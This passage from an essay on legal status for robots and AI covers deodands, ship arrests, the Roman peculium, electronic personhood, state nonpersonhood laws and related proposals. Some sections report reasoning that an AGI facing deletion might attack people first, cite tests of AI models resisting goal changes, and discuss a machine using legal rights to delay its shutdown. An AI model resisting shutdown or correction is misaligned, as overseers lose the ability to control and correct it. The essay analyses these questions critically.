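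In 1846, Lord Campbell persuaded Parliament to pass two acts, one letting families claim damages for a wrongful death and the other abolishing deodands. The preamble to the second calls the old law "unreasonable and inconvenient" (Western Australian Legislation, *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*). Abolishing deodands made the railways somewhat less hostile to wrongful-death claims.

A legislature could easily revive the deodand for robots, making the owner pay even if nobody could explain why the machine had killed someone. But the payment would go to the state and depend on the machine's value, so a death caused by a cheap delivery robot would lead to a smaller payment than one caused by an expensive robotaxi. The 1846 reform sent the money to the family but required proof that somebody had done wrong, which is hard to show when a robot behaves unpredictably. Strict liability would compensate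 the family without requiring that proof, and the court would not have to treat the robot as guilty of anything.

### Ships

The suit against the wreck of the *Central America* was an action *in rem*, Latin for "against the thing". Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Supplemental Rules for Certain Admiralty and Maritime Claims*, the claimant files a sworn complaint that names the ship. A judge reviews the complaint and, if the conditions for an action *in rem* appear to exist, authorises a warrant for the ship's arrest. A marshal then takes charge of the ship. The owner can usually free it by providing security for the claim. Otherwise the court may sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

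This was useful because a shipowner might live on another continent and have no other property within the court's reach, but the ship had to come into port.

In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship under a statute against piracy, even though its American owners were innocent. Their captain, Joseph Nunez, had left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage and then attacked several ships without provocation. The court let the owners keep the cargo. Justice Joseph Story wrote that admiralty courts often treat the vessel as the offender because this is "the only adequate means" of suppressing the wrong or compensating the victims. He quoted an earlier judgment by Chief Justice John Marshall, who accepted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but reasoned that a vessel "acts and speaks by the master", meaning its captain.

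A claim can also follow a ship to a new owner. In *Daniel Harmer v William Errington Bell and Others* (1851), a Scottish steamer called the *Bold Buccleugh* ran down an English vessel in the Humber and sailed for Scotland before anyone could arrest it. Its owners then sold it to Harmer, who knew nothing about the claim. When the steamer returned to England, the owners of the English vessel had it arrested. The Privy Council held that the collision had created a lien, a claim over the ship itself, which survived the sale.

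American courts take the idea of the ship as defendant further than English courts do. In the United States, a ship may be liable even if its owner had leased it out and was not personally responsible for the crew. The owner can then lose the ship but owes nothing more. English judges have moved towards treating a claim against a ship as a way of bringing its owner to court, and in 1997 the House of Lords held that the owners are in substance parties to the claim.

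This procedure would suit valuable robots with foreign or untraceable operators. If a heavy construction robot injured a passer-by and its operator had no other assets in the country, a court could seize the robot and sell it. A lien would stop the operator from defeating the claim by selling the robot first.

Arresting a small robot would do much less for someone it hurt. A $2,500 Kiwibot would hardly pay for an ambulance and a night in hospital, let alone for the lifelong impairment that Trudy Perez alleges. Letting her seize the operator's whole fleet would help more, but most of those robots would have had nothing to do with her accident. An AI agent is even harder to arrest, because its operator can delete the running copy and start another elsewhere.

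### The Roman peculium

Ancient Roman law treated enslaved people as property. Their owners could sell them, but also relied on them as estate managers, bankers and merchants. This created a problem for anyone who did business with them, because an enslaved person owned nothing that a creditor could claim.

Roman law allowed an owner to let an enslaved person manage a fund called the *peculium*. Pagallo (2011), in *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, explains that the fund still legally belonged to the owner but worked almost like a limited company. Suppose an enslaved man traded in wool with a fund worth 10,000 sesterces and failed to pay a supplier. The supplier could sue the owner but normally recover no more than the value of the fund. An owner who had ordered the purchase, or put the man in charge of the business, could be liable for the whole debt.

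Pagallo takes up a suggestion by the lawyer Andrew Katz that robots and AI agents could have similar funds. The travel agency, for example, would set money aside for its booking agent's deals. A hotel could rely on that money, and the agency would not risk ruin if the agent ordered 400 rooms by mistake.

Limiting the owner's liability to a fund works less well for injuries than for contracts. A hotel can ask how large the fund is and refuse to deal with the agent, but a pedestrian has no such chance before a robot hits her. Pagallo suggests that the owner's liability for injuries might stop at the value of the fund plus compulsory insurance. Unless the law set both amounts high enough, the injured person would bear part of the loss instead of the company that chose to use the robot. Roman law had a separate rule for wrongs such as theft, under which the owner could either pay the damages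 or hand the enslaved person over to the victim.

Many scholars reject the comparison with slavery altogether. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) warns that equating AI with oppressed human beings risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. Slavery was wrong because it denied freedom to people who were entitled to it, and nobody has shown that today's robots are. The comparison can also mislead about why the fund worked. An enslaved manager could negotiate, worry about his reputation and hope to buy his freedom with his savings. A robot has no such reason to look after its fund, so the incentive to be careful has to come from the company that controls it.

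Reformers don't need the analogy. Roman fathers gave the same kind of fund to their free sons, who could not own property while under their father's authority. Today a company can put money into a subsidiary and have it run the robot. Chesterman thinks corporate structures like this could serve AI systems, provided any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that already apply to companies. Judges can sometimes disregard the separate legal status of a company that its owners have used for fraud, and a new fund for robots would need the same safeguard.

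### Animals in German law

Since 1990, § 90a of the German Civil Code has stated that animals are not things and that special statutes protect them. But under its third sentence, the rules for things still apply to animals, with the necessary modifications, unless the law provides otherwise (Global Animal Law's *Animal Welfare Act*). A German can therefore still buy, own and sell a dog.

*Animal Rights Law* (Aiwanger, 2026) describes the practical effects of these modifications. Someone who injures a dog may have to pay a vet's bill that exceeds the dog's market price. Creditors generally cannot seize a pet to satisfy its owner's debts. When a couple divorce, a court applies the rule for household objects to their dog, but it also considers where the dog would be better off, much as it would for a child.

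Other rules have hardly changed. The Federal Court of Justice refused compensation to a woman who fell seriously ill from shock after a tractor ran over her dog, although it might have compensated her for witnessing the death of a close relative. A cat cannot inherit a house, so an owner who wants to provide for a cat has to leave the house to a person and require that person to look after the animal. Aiwanger counts 18 countries, most of them European, whose civil codes now state that animals are not things. Yet in 2025 the European Court of Justice held that a pet on a flight counts as baggage, which limits what the airline must pay if it loses the animal.

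The new status also did not make animals responsible for the harm they do. Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* explains that the animal's keeper normally has to pay for the harm, and the victim does not have to prove fault. The keeper of a working animal, such as a farmer's cow, can escape liability by showing that he took proper care.

A legislature could copy § 90a for robots, but the useful part would be the modifications. It could let the owner of a damaged companion robot recover the cost of restoring its memory, even if a new robot would be cheaper. It could stop creditors from taking a disabled person's care robot. Both rules would protect people who depend on a robot, and neither requires a declaration that robots are not things. The declaration in § 90a reflects the fact that animals can suffer, and extending it to robots would suggest that they can too, which the evidence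 does not yet support.

### Delivery robots as pedestrians

Some American statutes go further than § 90a in their wording. Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017. The current text, published by FindLaw, gives a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Pennsylvania followed in 2020 with a law under which a delivery robot of up to 550 pounds "shall be regulated as a pedestrian and shall not be deemed a vehicle". FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* counted 12 states with delivery-robot laws soon afterwards, and suggests that the pedestrian label was the easiest way to regulate a machine that shares the sidewalk with people.

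The label saves the legislature from writing a new traffic code. Drivers already have to stop for someone on a crosswalk, so they have to stop for the robot too. The robot has to wait at pedestrian signals. Without the label, police and courts might treat the robot as a motor vehicle, which normally has to keep off the sidewalk.

The other duties in these laws show that legislators were addressing the people who operate and use the robots. In Virginia, a robot must carry an identification number and its operator's name, the operator must have at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and anyone who uses the robot to commit a crime is criminally liable. New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* sets the same insurance minimum and requires an operator to monitor or control the robot. New Hampshire also requires the robot to yield to human pedestrians on sidewalks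 and crosswalks, so the state does not treat the two as equals even there.

A robot has a pedestrian's rights only under the traffic rules. A driver who ignores a crosswalk and crushes a robot has damaged the operator's property but has not killed anyone. In Philadelphia, classifying Avride's robots as pedestrians gives them no obvious priority over Carolyn Marvin, who is also a pedestrian. FindLaw jokes uneasily about a future in which kicking a robot counts as assault, but these statutes don't change the law of assault.

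Virginia's insurance rule probably matters more to injured people than the pedestrian label does, but it offers them limited protection. The required $100,000 covers the "combined operations" of all the robots under an operator's control, so a company with 500 robots needs no more insurance than a company with one. A single spinal injury could easily cost more than $100,000, and if two robots hurt people in the same year, the victims might have to share the money. The state could raise the minimum or make it grow with the fleet without changing the robots' legal status.

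### Personhood as a bundle

Lawyers have usually assumed that everything is either a person, able to hold rights and duties, or a thing. Visa Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, argues that this division fits the law badly. Enslaved people in the American South were property for most purposes, but states could prosecute them for crimes and they could appeal their convictions. Many theorists think that laws against cruelty give animals rights, yet few lawyers would call animals legal persons.

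Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, instead describes personhood as a bundle of separable "incidents". A legal person holds many of them but need not hold them all:

- **Protections and basic capacities.** The law protects the holder's life, liberty and body. The holder can own property and benefit from contracts, and nobody can own the holder.
- **Remedies.** Someone can sue in the holder's name, the courts can recognise harm to the holder, and the holder can count as the victim of a crime.
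- **Competences.** The holder can exercise these rights without a representative, for example by making a contract.
- **Responsibility.** The holder can be liable in criminal law and tort.

A baby has only the first two groups, which Kurki calls passive, while an adult normally has the active ones too. He defines a thing separately, as something that people can own, so an entity can be partly a person and partly a thing. A medieval outlaw was neither, because he had lost his legal rights but nobody could own him.

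His list makes it easier to see how little each historical model granted:

| Model | Incidents granted | Main incidents withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Deodand | None, though forfeiture resembled criminal responsibility | All rights and competences |
| Ship | Responsibility, limited to the ship's own value; being sued by name | Protections, property, freedom from being owned |
| Enslaved person with a *peculium* | Competence to trade and make contracts | Liberty, ownership of the fund, freedom from being owned |
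| Animal in German law | Some protection of life and body | Property, standing to sue, freedom from being owned |
| Delivery robot | None; the operator gains access to the sidewalk | All |

The delivery robot in the last row has no rights under either of the two main theories Kurki outlines, even though Virginia's statute uses the word "rights". Under the interest theory, a right belongs to someone whose interests are served by another person's duty. A driver's duty to stop at a crosswalk serves the robot's operator and the customer, but the robot has no known interests of its own. Under the will theory, a right belongs to whoever can enforce or waive the duty, and only the operator can do that.

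A drawback of the bundle theory, which Kurki acknowledges, is that it gives no exact point at which something becomes a person, whereas the traditional view draws a fairly clear line. Raffael Fasel has proposed keeping a simpler test, under which a legal person is anything that holds fundamental rights. A judge applying a statute that protects "persons" may well prefer Fasel's test, because the judge needs a yes or no answer. A legislature has more freedom and can ask which incidents of personhood would solve a particular problem.

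The law cannot combine these incidents at random, however. In an earlier chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki argues that only an AI whose existence matters for its own sake could have a purely passive status like a baby's, and that any other AI could be a legal person only because of what it can do, such as making contracts. Some incidents are also useless on their own. Making a robot pay for the harm it caused would achieve nothing unless the robot could also own money.

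## What would an intermediate legal status for robots contain?

A legislature creating a status between person and thing would have to decide which machines qualify, what protections and duties they get, who pays when one hurts somebody, and who represents it in court. Most modern proposals cover the first two questions in more detail than the last two. Several would give robots duties but no protection. One proposal, which includes some of the most generous rights, would let AI systems own property and make contracts in order to keep humans safe.

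### The electronic person

The best-known proposal is in the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Members asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider six ways of dealing with harm caused by robots. The last was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution did not change the law, and the Commission was free to decline.

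The Parliament defined smart robots broadly. A smart robot must gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings and have some physical form. It must not be biologically alive, and it does not have to learn from experience. Many robot vacuum cleaners would meet this definition, but the Parliament did not explain how much more sophisticated a robot would have to be to become an electronic person.

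Other items on the list suggest where the money might come from. Makers or owners would insure their robots, and a fund would cover harm that no insurance covered. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, so that anyone could look up its fund and see who had paid into it. In return, the contributors might have limited liability. The Parliament seems to have meant this limit for property damage, because it also insisted that the law not restrict compensation for other harm merely because a non-human had caused it. A pedestrian whose hip was broken by a robot should therefore be compensated in full, but it is unclear who would pay her once the fund ran out.

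An electronic person might be able to deal with other people in its own name but would have no protection from its owner. Under a model licence attached to the resolution, designers should fit kill switches. The Parliament named nobody to represent the robot in court. It added that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Unlike the 2016 draft, the adopted text makes a robot's trainer more responsible as the robot becomes more autonomous.

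In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject the status, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) counted more than 150 experts among the signatories, while UP Magazine put the number at 220. The signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo (2018) reports that they considered and rejected three models for it: the human being, the company and the trust. They argued that a company was a poor model because human beings represent and direct it.

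That is a fair criticism of what the Parliament wrote. A legislature could answer it by appointing a manager for each robot, but the result would look much like a company that owns one robot, which people can already set up.

The Commission published its plans for AI on 25 April 2018 without mentioning electronic persons, and the European Parliament later changed its mind. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The vote was 626 in favour and 25 against, with 40 abstentions (European Parliament summary, 2020).

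Members of the European Parliament wanted operators to pay instead, much as car owners do, and to be strictly liable for high-risk systems that act autonomously. They defined operators to include both the company that uses a system and the company that supplies it with data and support. A victim could have claimed the full amount from either company, and the two would then have split the cost. The Commission did not adopt this plan and proposed the weaker AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

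### A shield for the people behind the robot

Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main case against electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warned that people could use a robot with legal personality to shield themselves from liability, and that the robot could violate other people's rights with no effective way to hold it to account. They thought the moral case for robot personhood was too doubtful to justify these risks.

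Chesterman illustrates the first abuse with a driverless car that is its own legal person. Its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which would be "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". A delivery company could also register each of its robots separately, put a small fund behind each one and keep the profits.

Pagallo replies that this objection confuses personhood with accountability. He distinguishes legal persons, which have rights and duties of their own, from accountable agents, which can create rights and obligations for somebody else. Enslaved Romans who traded with a *peculium* were accountable agents but not persons, and he thinks an AI system could have the same status. He would use experiments to find out whether this would be useful, such as those in the special zones Japan has set up for testing new technology.

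His distinction shows that a legislature could let robots make binding deals without moving toward full personhood. Liability shields remain a worry, because a fund like the *peculium* protects the owner if the fund is too small to cover the victim's loss and nobody else has to pay the rest. The legislature could keep the owner and maker fully liable for the rest, but then the victim gains mainly from the fund, which does not require the robot to have any special status.

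Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. AI systems differ from companies, the usual comparison, because a company is a group of people and a court can trace its decisions back to them, whereas an AI system may act for reasons that even its creators can't explain. He would rather require companies to keep their systems traceable, supervise them and set money aside for possible harm. In limited fields such as automated trading, a system might have "agency status", which would let it act on behalf of people but never in its own name.

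He would reconsider if a machine ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. Those conditions are sensible for a status that exists for the machine's own sake, but they matter less for one meant to compensate victims, since companies have legal status without being conscious. The better objection to a status meant to compensate victims is that it may make them less likely to be paid.

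### Partial legal capacity in Germany

The German concept of *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, avoids much of this problem by letting something take part in the legal system for only some purposes. An unborn child, for example, can inherit if it is later born alive, although full legal capacity begins at birth.

Jan-Erik Schirmer, a German law professor, proposed in 2020 that AI systems should have this kind of capacity, but only as far as their work as sophisticated servants requires. Gunther Teubner, a legal sociologist in Frankfurt, had argued in 2018 for something similar for software agents that make real decisions under uncertainty. Both reject full personhood. The agent could bind its principal to a contract, and its operator would be liable for its mistakes as if a servant had made them. Because the operator would be the defendant and would pay, the agent would not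 need its own money or lawyer.

Partial legal capacity would help a patient injured by a hospital's robot in Germany. Under German contract law, the hospital is responsible for the fault of people it uses to perform its obligations, but a robot cannot be at fault, so it is doubtful whether the rule applies. Partial capacity would let the court treat the robot's error like a nurse's. A visitor who has no contract with the hospital would gain less, since in tort an employer can escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised its employee carefully. Teubner would remove that defence for AI. Where many programs interact and nobody can tell which one caused the harm, he would have the industry pay into a common fund.

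A legislature could get much the same result as partial capacity by extending vicarious liability to robots. The advantage of partial capacity is that German judges are already used to it. Its drawback is that the word "capacity" may lead people to ask what else the robot is capable of.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such an agent could commit fraud or break into a bank's computers, so they want companies to design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They call an agent that puts its user above the law an "AI henchman".

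The agent would be what *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes as a legal actor without legal personhood. It would have duties but no matching rights. Nobody could fine the agent, because it would own nothing, but its duties would give the law a standard for judging its behaviour. If the ban on market manipulation applied to a bank's trading agent itself, a regulator could find that the agent had broken the law even if no employee had. The regulator could then penalise the bank or forbid it to use the agent again. The bank would pay any penalty and speak for the agent at any hearing.

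*The Law-Following AI Framework* questions whether companies can reliably build agents that obey the law. An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote, but a modern AI system learns its behaviour in training, and its developers cannot reduce that behaviour to fixed rules. They can therefore test whether an agent usually obeys the law, but they cannot simply program it to do so.

Obeying the law may also not be enough. Legislators wrote most laws with humans in mind, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless when a person does it may be damaging when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation that work tolerably well on people. One answer is to amend the laws. Another is to train agents to reason about law as a good lawyer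 does and to accept it as a standard for their conduct, rather than merely look for ways to avoid sanctions.

This approach can appeal to people who disagree about AI rights. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 32 authors, including Diamantis, who argued against personhood for robots, and Peter Salib, who wants to give some AI systems rights.

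### Three tiers, and how to measure them

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, would base a machine's status on its role in people's lives. A regulator would score each machine as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking. The pattern of scores would place it in one of three tiers:

- **Confined actors**, such as factory arms and diagnostic software, would remain products, with strict safety certification and liability for their makers.
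- **Socially aware interactors**, such as companion robots and AI tutors, would have limited rights: protection against arbitrary deactivation, a right to "functional integrity", and standing in disputes that affect their main relationships. Their makers and operators would owe duties of care to the people who use them, and would have to explain what the machines can do and keep the service going.
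- **Fully integrated agents**, such as a future system that runs a city and sets its own long-term goals, would have "qualified legal personhood". They could make agreements, hold specified rights and be liable for what they do.

The intermediate status would protect some robots already on sale from their owners, without requiring evidence that the robots feel anything. Ning and Ding argue that protecting a robot can protect the person who relies on it, such as an old woman who would suffer if the maker switched off her companion robot to save money.

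But in that case it would be simpler to give the right to her. She could enforce it against the maker, and she could give it up if she grew tired of the robot. If the robot has the right, somebody has to exercise it on the robot's behalf, and Ning and Ding do not name a guardian. The maker would be a poor choice, since it might want to replace the robot with a newer model. For the middle tier, Ning and Ding would use pilot schemes to test combinations of liability and insurance. They do not explain how a machine in the top tier would acquire assets.

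Deciding which machines belong in the middle tier would be hard. To score social relationships, a regulator would use questionnaires about how lifelike and likeable people find the robot, measures of its place in their social networks, and reports from the people affected. Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the combined scores, that different assessors might disagree, and that the boundaries need more work. The same robot might also qualify in one country but not in another, because cultures differ in how readily people form relationships with machines.

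Paro, the robotic seal found in nursing homes, might score well on social relationships and poorly on everything else. Ning and Ding's table of tiers would probably exclude it from the middle tier, which requires engagement on at least three dimensions. Under their scoring procedure, however, any machine with a moderate social score is a candidate for that tier, whatever its other scores.

A robot can also change tier without anyone altering it. If a lonely man starts confiding in his cleaning robot, the robot may move up a tier at its next assessment, which could come after 12 months of use or a major software update. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the man, but the maker cannot know at the time of sale what duties it will have. Some makers would respond by removing obvious social features while keeping people just as attached. Ning and Ding call this "tier gaming" and would rely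 on independent auditors to catch it.

### A company's status or a birth certificate

Alexander and colleagues doubt that an intermediate status can last. They think the law will have to decide, for each kind of AI system, whether to leave it as an object, create a fictional person for it, or recognise it as a person in the way human beings are.

The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. Alexander and colleagues argue that when a legislature makes a river a legal person, the person is really an organisation of people who act for the river, since no statute can bring a river into existence. A fictional person for a robot would likewise be a legal body associated with the robot. People would run this body and speak for it, and the legislature could give it any rights and debts it chose.

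The law can only recognise human beings, because it does not create them. It does so through legal identity, the United Nations' term for an official record of basic facts, such as a name and a date and place of birth, that ends with a death certificate. In most countries, legal identity brings basic rights, including life, due process and freedom from slavery. If a robot had legal identity, nobody could own that robot, and deleting it might be a kind of killing.

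The case for such a large step rests on coherence, the idea that a legal system should not contradict itself. Alexander and colleagues ask what will happen when people want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, none of which is possible with an object. They tentatively conclude that treating today's systems as objects is adequate, but that legal identity may be the best choice for some future systems.

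People's wishes for their robots are weak evidence that the law has become incoherent. Someone who wants to provide for a robot could leave money to a person who must look after the robot, as German cat owners do for their cats. Legal identity also requires a clear individual, as Alexander and colleagues recognise when they limit it to systems that are "suitably individuated". If one program controls a thousand bodies, or somebody copies it, a registrar would have to decide how many identities to register.

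### Rights for the sake of human safety

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a different kind of machine, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They focus on AGIs that have goals partly in conflict with ours, can think strategically and have at least moderate power to act in the world. Their argument does not depend on whether such a system is conscious.

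They argue that treating such a system as property makes it more dangerous. Its owner may delete or retrain it as soon as its goals turn out to differ from the owner's, and the state will back the owner. A system that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to get in before it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs, in which the first number is what the AIs get and the second is what human beings get:

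| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better in peace than in war. But each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does (1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't), so both attack. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect to be deleted.

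In one version of the model, a right not to be switched off leads an AI to obey people who exploit it, because the right raises its payoff from obeying to 1,500, while fighting would bring only 1,000. But these numbers are a guess, and the AI would stop obeying if obedience turned out to be worth less than 1,000. People would also find it hard to make a convincing promise to keep respecting the right, because every protection for the AI leaves them worse off in some way.

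Salib and Goldstein would instead give AGIs the right to make contracts. An AGI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. It would also need the right to own property, or its owner could take whatever it earned. And it would need the right to sue people who deliberately harm it, or they could extort its work by threatening to destroy it. An AGI with these rights could speak for itself in court and use its own money to pay its debts.

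Trade helps because both sides gain and can trade again, while a war happens only once. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

The calculation doesn't account for how people, and perhaps AIs, value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein think that including this would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each side values every trade 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking still has the higher payoff. In their model, trading is better than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. This shows that peace depends on both sides being very patient, though it doesn't refute the argument, because the numbers are illustrative.

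Peace also depends on trust, because even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but not certain, and Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still occur. Their argument provides no reason to grant any rights to a delivery robot or a care robot that cannot plan a strategy against its owner.

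### Switching off a protected machine

Any protection for robots may make it harder to stop one when necessary. The 2017 resolution avoided this conflict by giving electronic persons no protection and calling for human control over intelligent machines at all times. Ning and Ding's middle tier forbids only "arbitrary" deactivation, so people could presumably still stop a robot that is hurting someone. Legal identity would create the sharpest conflict, because it would give a robot something like a right to life.

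Distinguishing between pausing a robot and erasing it would remove much of the difficulty, because a paused robot can start again with its memory intact. The law could let an operator, a police officer or a regulator pause any robot immediately, but require a good reason and some notice before anyone erased a protected one. Similarly, the police may arrest a dangerous person on the spot but may not punish that person without a trial.

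If an update makes ten thousand care robots unsafe, a regulator has to stop them all within minutes and cannot hold a hearing for each one. A single hearing about the update, held after the robots have stopped, would be enough to protect their users' interests. But the repair may also change how each robot behaves, and a right to functional integrity would give someone grounds to challenge the repair.

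The most serious case is a machine that resists being shut down. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. A capable system with a right to continue running could use that right to delay its shutdown, perhaps with help from people who had grown fond of it. Chesterman thinks a kill switch is reassuring only while machines remain fallible, which is a reason to keep the legal power to use it as simple as possible. Any legal challenge should come after the pause, and filing it should not restart the machine.

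### Using the robot's behaviour as evidence

Some scholars want courts to examine a robot's behaviour without giving the robot any legal status. Under Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" approach, an AI system remains property. A court studies the system's goals, predictions and safety features for evidence of human fault. It then draws a graph linking the system to everyone who shaped its behaviour, including the developer, the companies that adapted and deployed it, and the user. The court traces the harm back through these links and divides responsibility among them. Mukherjee and Chang apply this approach to five kinds of case, from a driverless-car crash to a cartel of pricing algorithms.

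Nobody has to decide which machines qualify, since the method works on any system whose behaviour a court can examine. The robot has no rights that could delay a shutdown, and it can't shield anyone from liability, because a court looks to the people behind it. Evidence of the robot's behaviour can also clear a company that took proper care.

The method is also expensive, because a victim needs the robot's records and an expert to interpret them. If the evidence shows that everyone was careful, no one has to pay the victim. A legislature that wanted to compensate such victims would have to add insurance or strict liability, as the European Parliament proposed for high-risk systems in 2020.

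### One care robot under three schemes

Suppose a nursing home leases a robot that lifts residents out of bed. The maker trained it to avoid injuries and to save time, and the short-staffed home has chosen the fast setting. One morning the robot lifts Ruth, an 84-year-old resident, too quickly and drops her, breaking her hip. Another resident, Karl, talks to the same robot every evening. The home wants to get rid of the robot.

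| | Electronic person | Ning and Ding's middle tier | Operational agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom Ruth claims against | The robot | The home and the maker | The home and the maker |
| What she has to show | That the robot caused the harm | Probably a breach of duty or a defect | Human fault, using the robot's behaviour as evidence |
| Who pays | The robot's insurer or fund | The home, the maker or their insurers | Whoever was at fault, in proportion |
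| What anyone owes the robot | Nothing | No arbitrary deactivation | Nothing |
| Who speaks for the robot | Nobody named, but probably the insurer | Nobody named | Nobody needs to |

If the robot were an electronic person, Ruth's family could use its number to find its fund in the register. They would not have to find out who chose the fast setting or why. If her losses exceeded the fund, the home and the maker would owe the rest only if the legislature had left them liable. If it had not, the company that chose speed over safety would be better off than under the present law. The home could scrap the robot the same afternoon without Karl's consent.

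Under Ning and Ding's scheme, Karl's evening conversations may put the robot in the middle tier. Ruth could still bring an ordinary product liability claim, but the additional duties that the home and the maker owe her might depend on whether another resident had befriended the machine. Dropping a patient is a good reason to stop the robot, so stopping it would not be arbitrary. The home would also have to consider Karl, so it might disable the robot's arms but let it keep talking, or move its memory into a machine that does not lift anyone.

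Under operational agency, Ruth's lawyer would ask for the robot's records. They might show that it had been trying to shorten its lifting times, that it had predicted a higher risk of slipping at the fast setting, and that it had no limit to stop it from making a lift above a certain level of risk. The push for shorter times and the missing limit point to the maker, who designed the training and could have added the limit. The home is also at fault if the maker had warned it not to use the fast setting with frail residents. A court could divide the damages between them. If the records showed instead that both had been careful and that nobody could have foreseen the risk, Ruth would receive nothing on this basis, even though the robot had dropped her in the same way.

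## Why are legislatures declaring that AI is not a person?

Four American states have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person, while scholars have been designing statuses between person and thing. These laws are precautions. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found that no court or jurisdiction had recognised a robot or an AI system as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. The exception is Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen but never published a document confirming this.

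### The four laws

Idaho acted first, with House Bill 720, which says that AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5 (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022), and it took effect on 1 July 2022. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had to replace her first draft because it denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exempting human beings, who are animals, or companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. The final version addresses both problems but does not define personhood.

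North Dakota followed with its Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), which changed the definition of "person" in the state code so that it "does not include" AI, animals, inanimate objects or elements of the environment. An earlier draft would have denied AI both personhood and "any right personhood entails", but legislators removed those words. The enacted bill therefore governs how statutes are read but does not ban granting personhood.

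Utah's House Bill 249, passed in 2024, is the strictest of the four. Under it, governmental entities, including the courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including AI, inanimate objects, plants and weather. The law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other person, such as a company.

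Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 began as a much broader proposal. LegiList's *SB 837* summarises a version that also defined "life", "natural person" and "human being", and counted the unborn as human beings from fertilisation. In April 2026 the Senate cut those definitions and kept only the rule that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware "or any type of machine". The bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the legislature's log as copied in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* still listed it as pending in June.

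Definitions like Tennessee's probably change the outcome of few cases. The Ninth Circuit did not need one to decide that "whoever" in the federal anti-hacking law means a person and does not include Perplexity's shopping assistant.

### Stalled and pending bills

Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state to declare that AI is not a person. In March 2026 its House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2, but the bill stopped in the Senate. According to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring back some of his ideas in new bills.

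*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, proposed a law in September 2026 under which AI could not be a person and people could not use it to avoid criminal liability. The rule on liability mostly restates existing law, because someone who commits a crime with a robot is guilty in the same way as someone who uses a crowbar.

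The Regulatory Review also lists bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri that copy Utah's eleven categories. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Its sponsor was responding to what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda", and AI was simply on the list he copied. The regular sessions in all three states had ended by June, so sponsors would probably have to reintroduce the bills.

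### Ohio's House Bill 469

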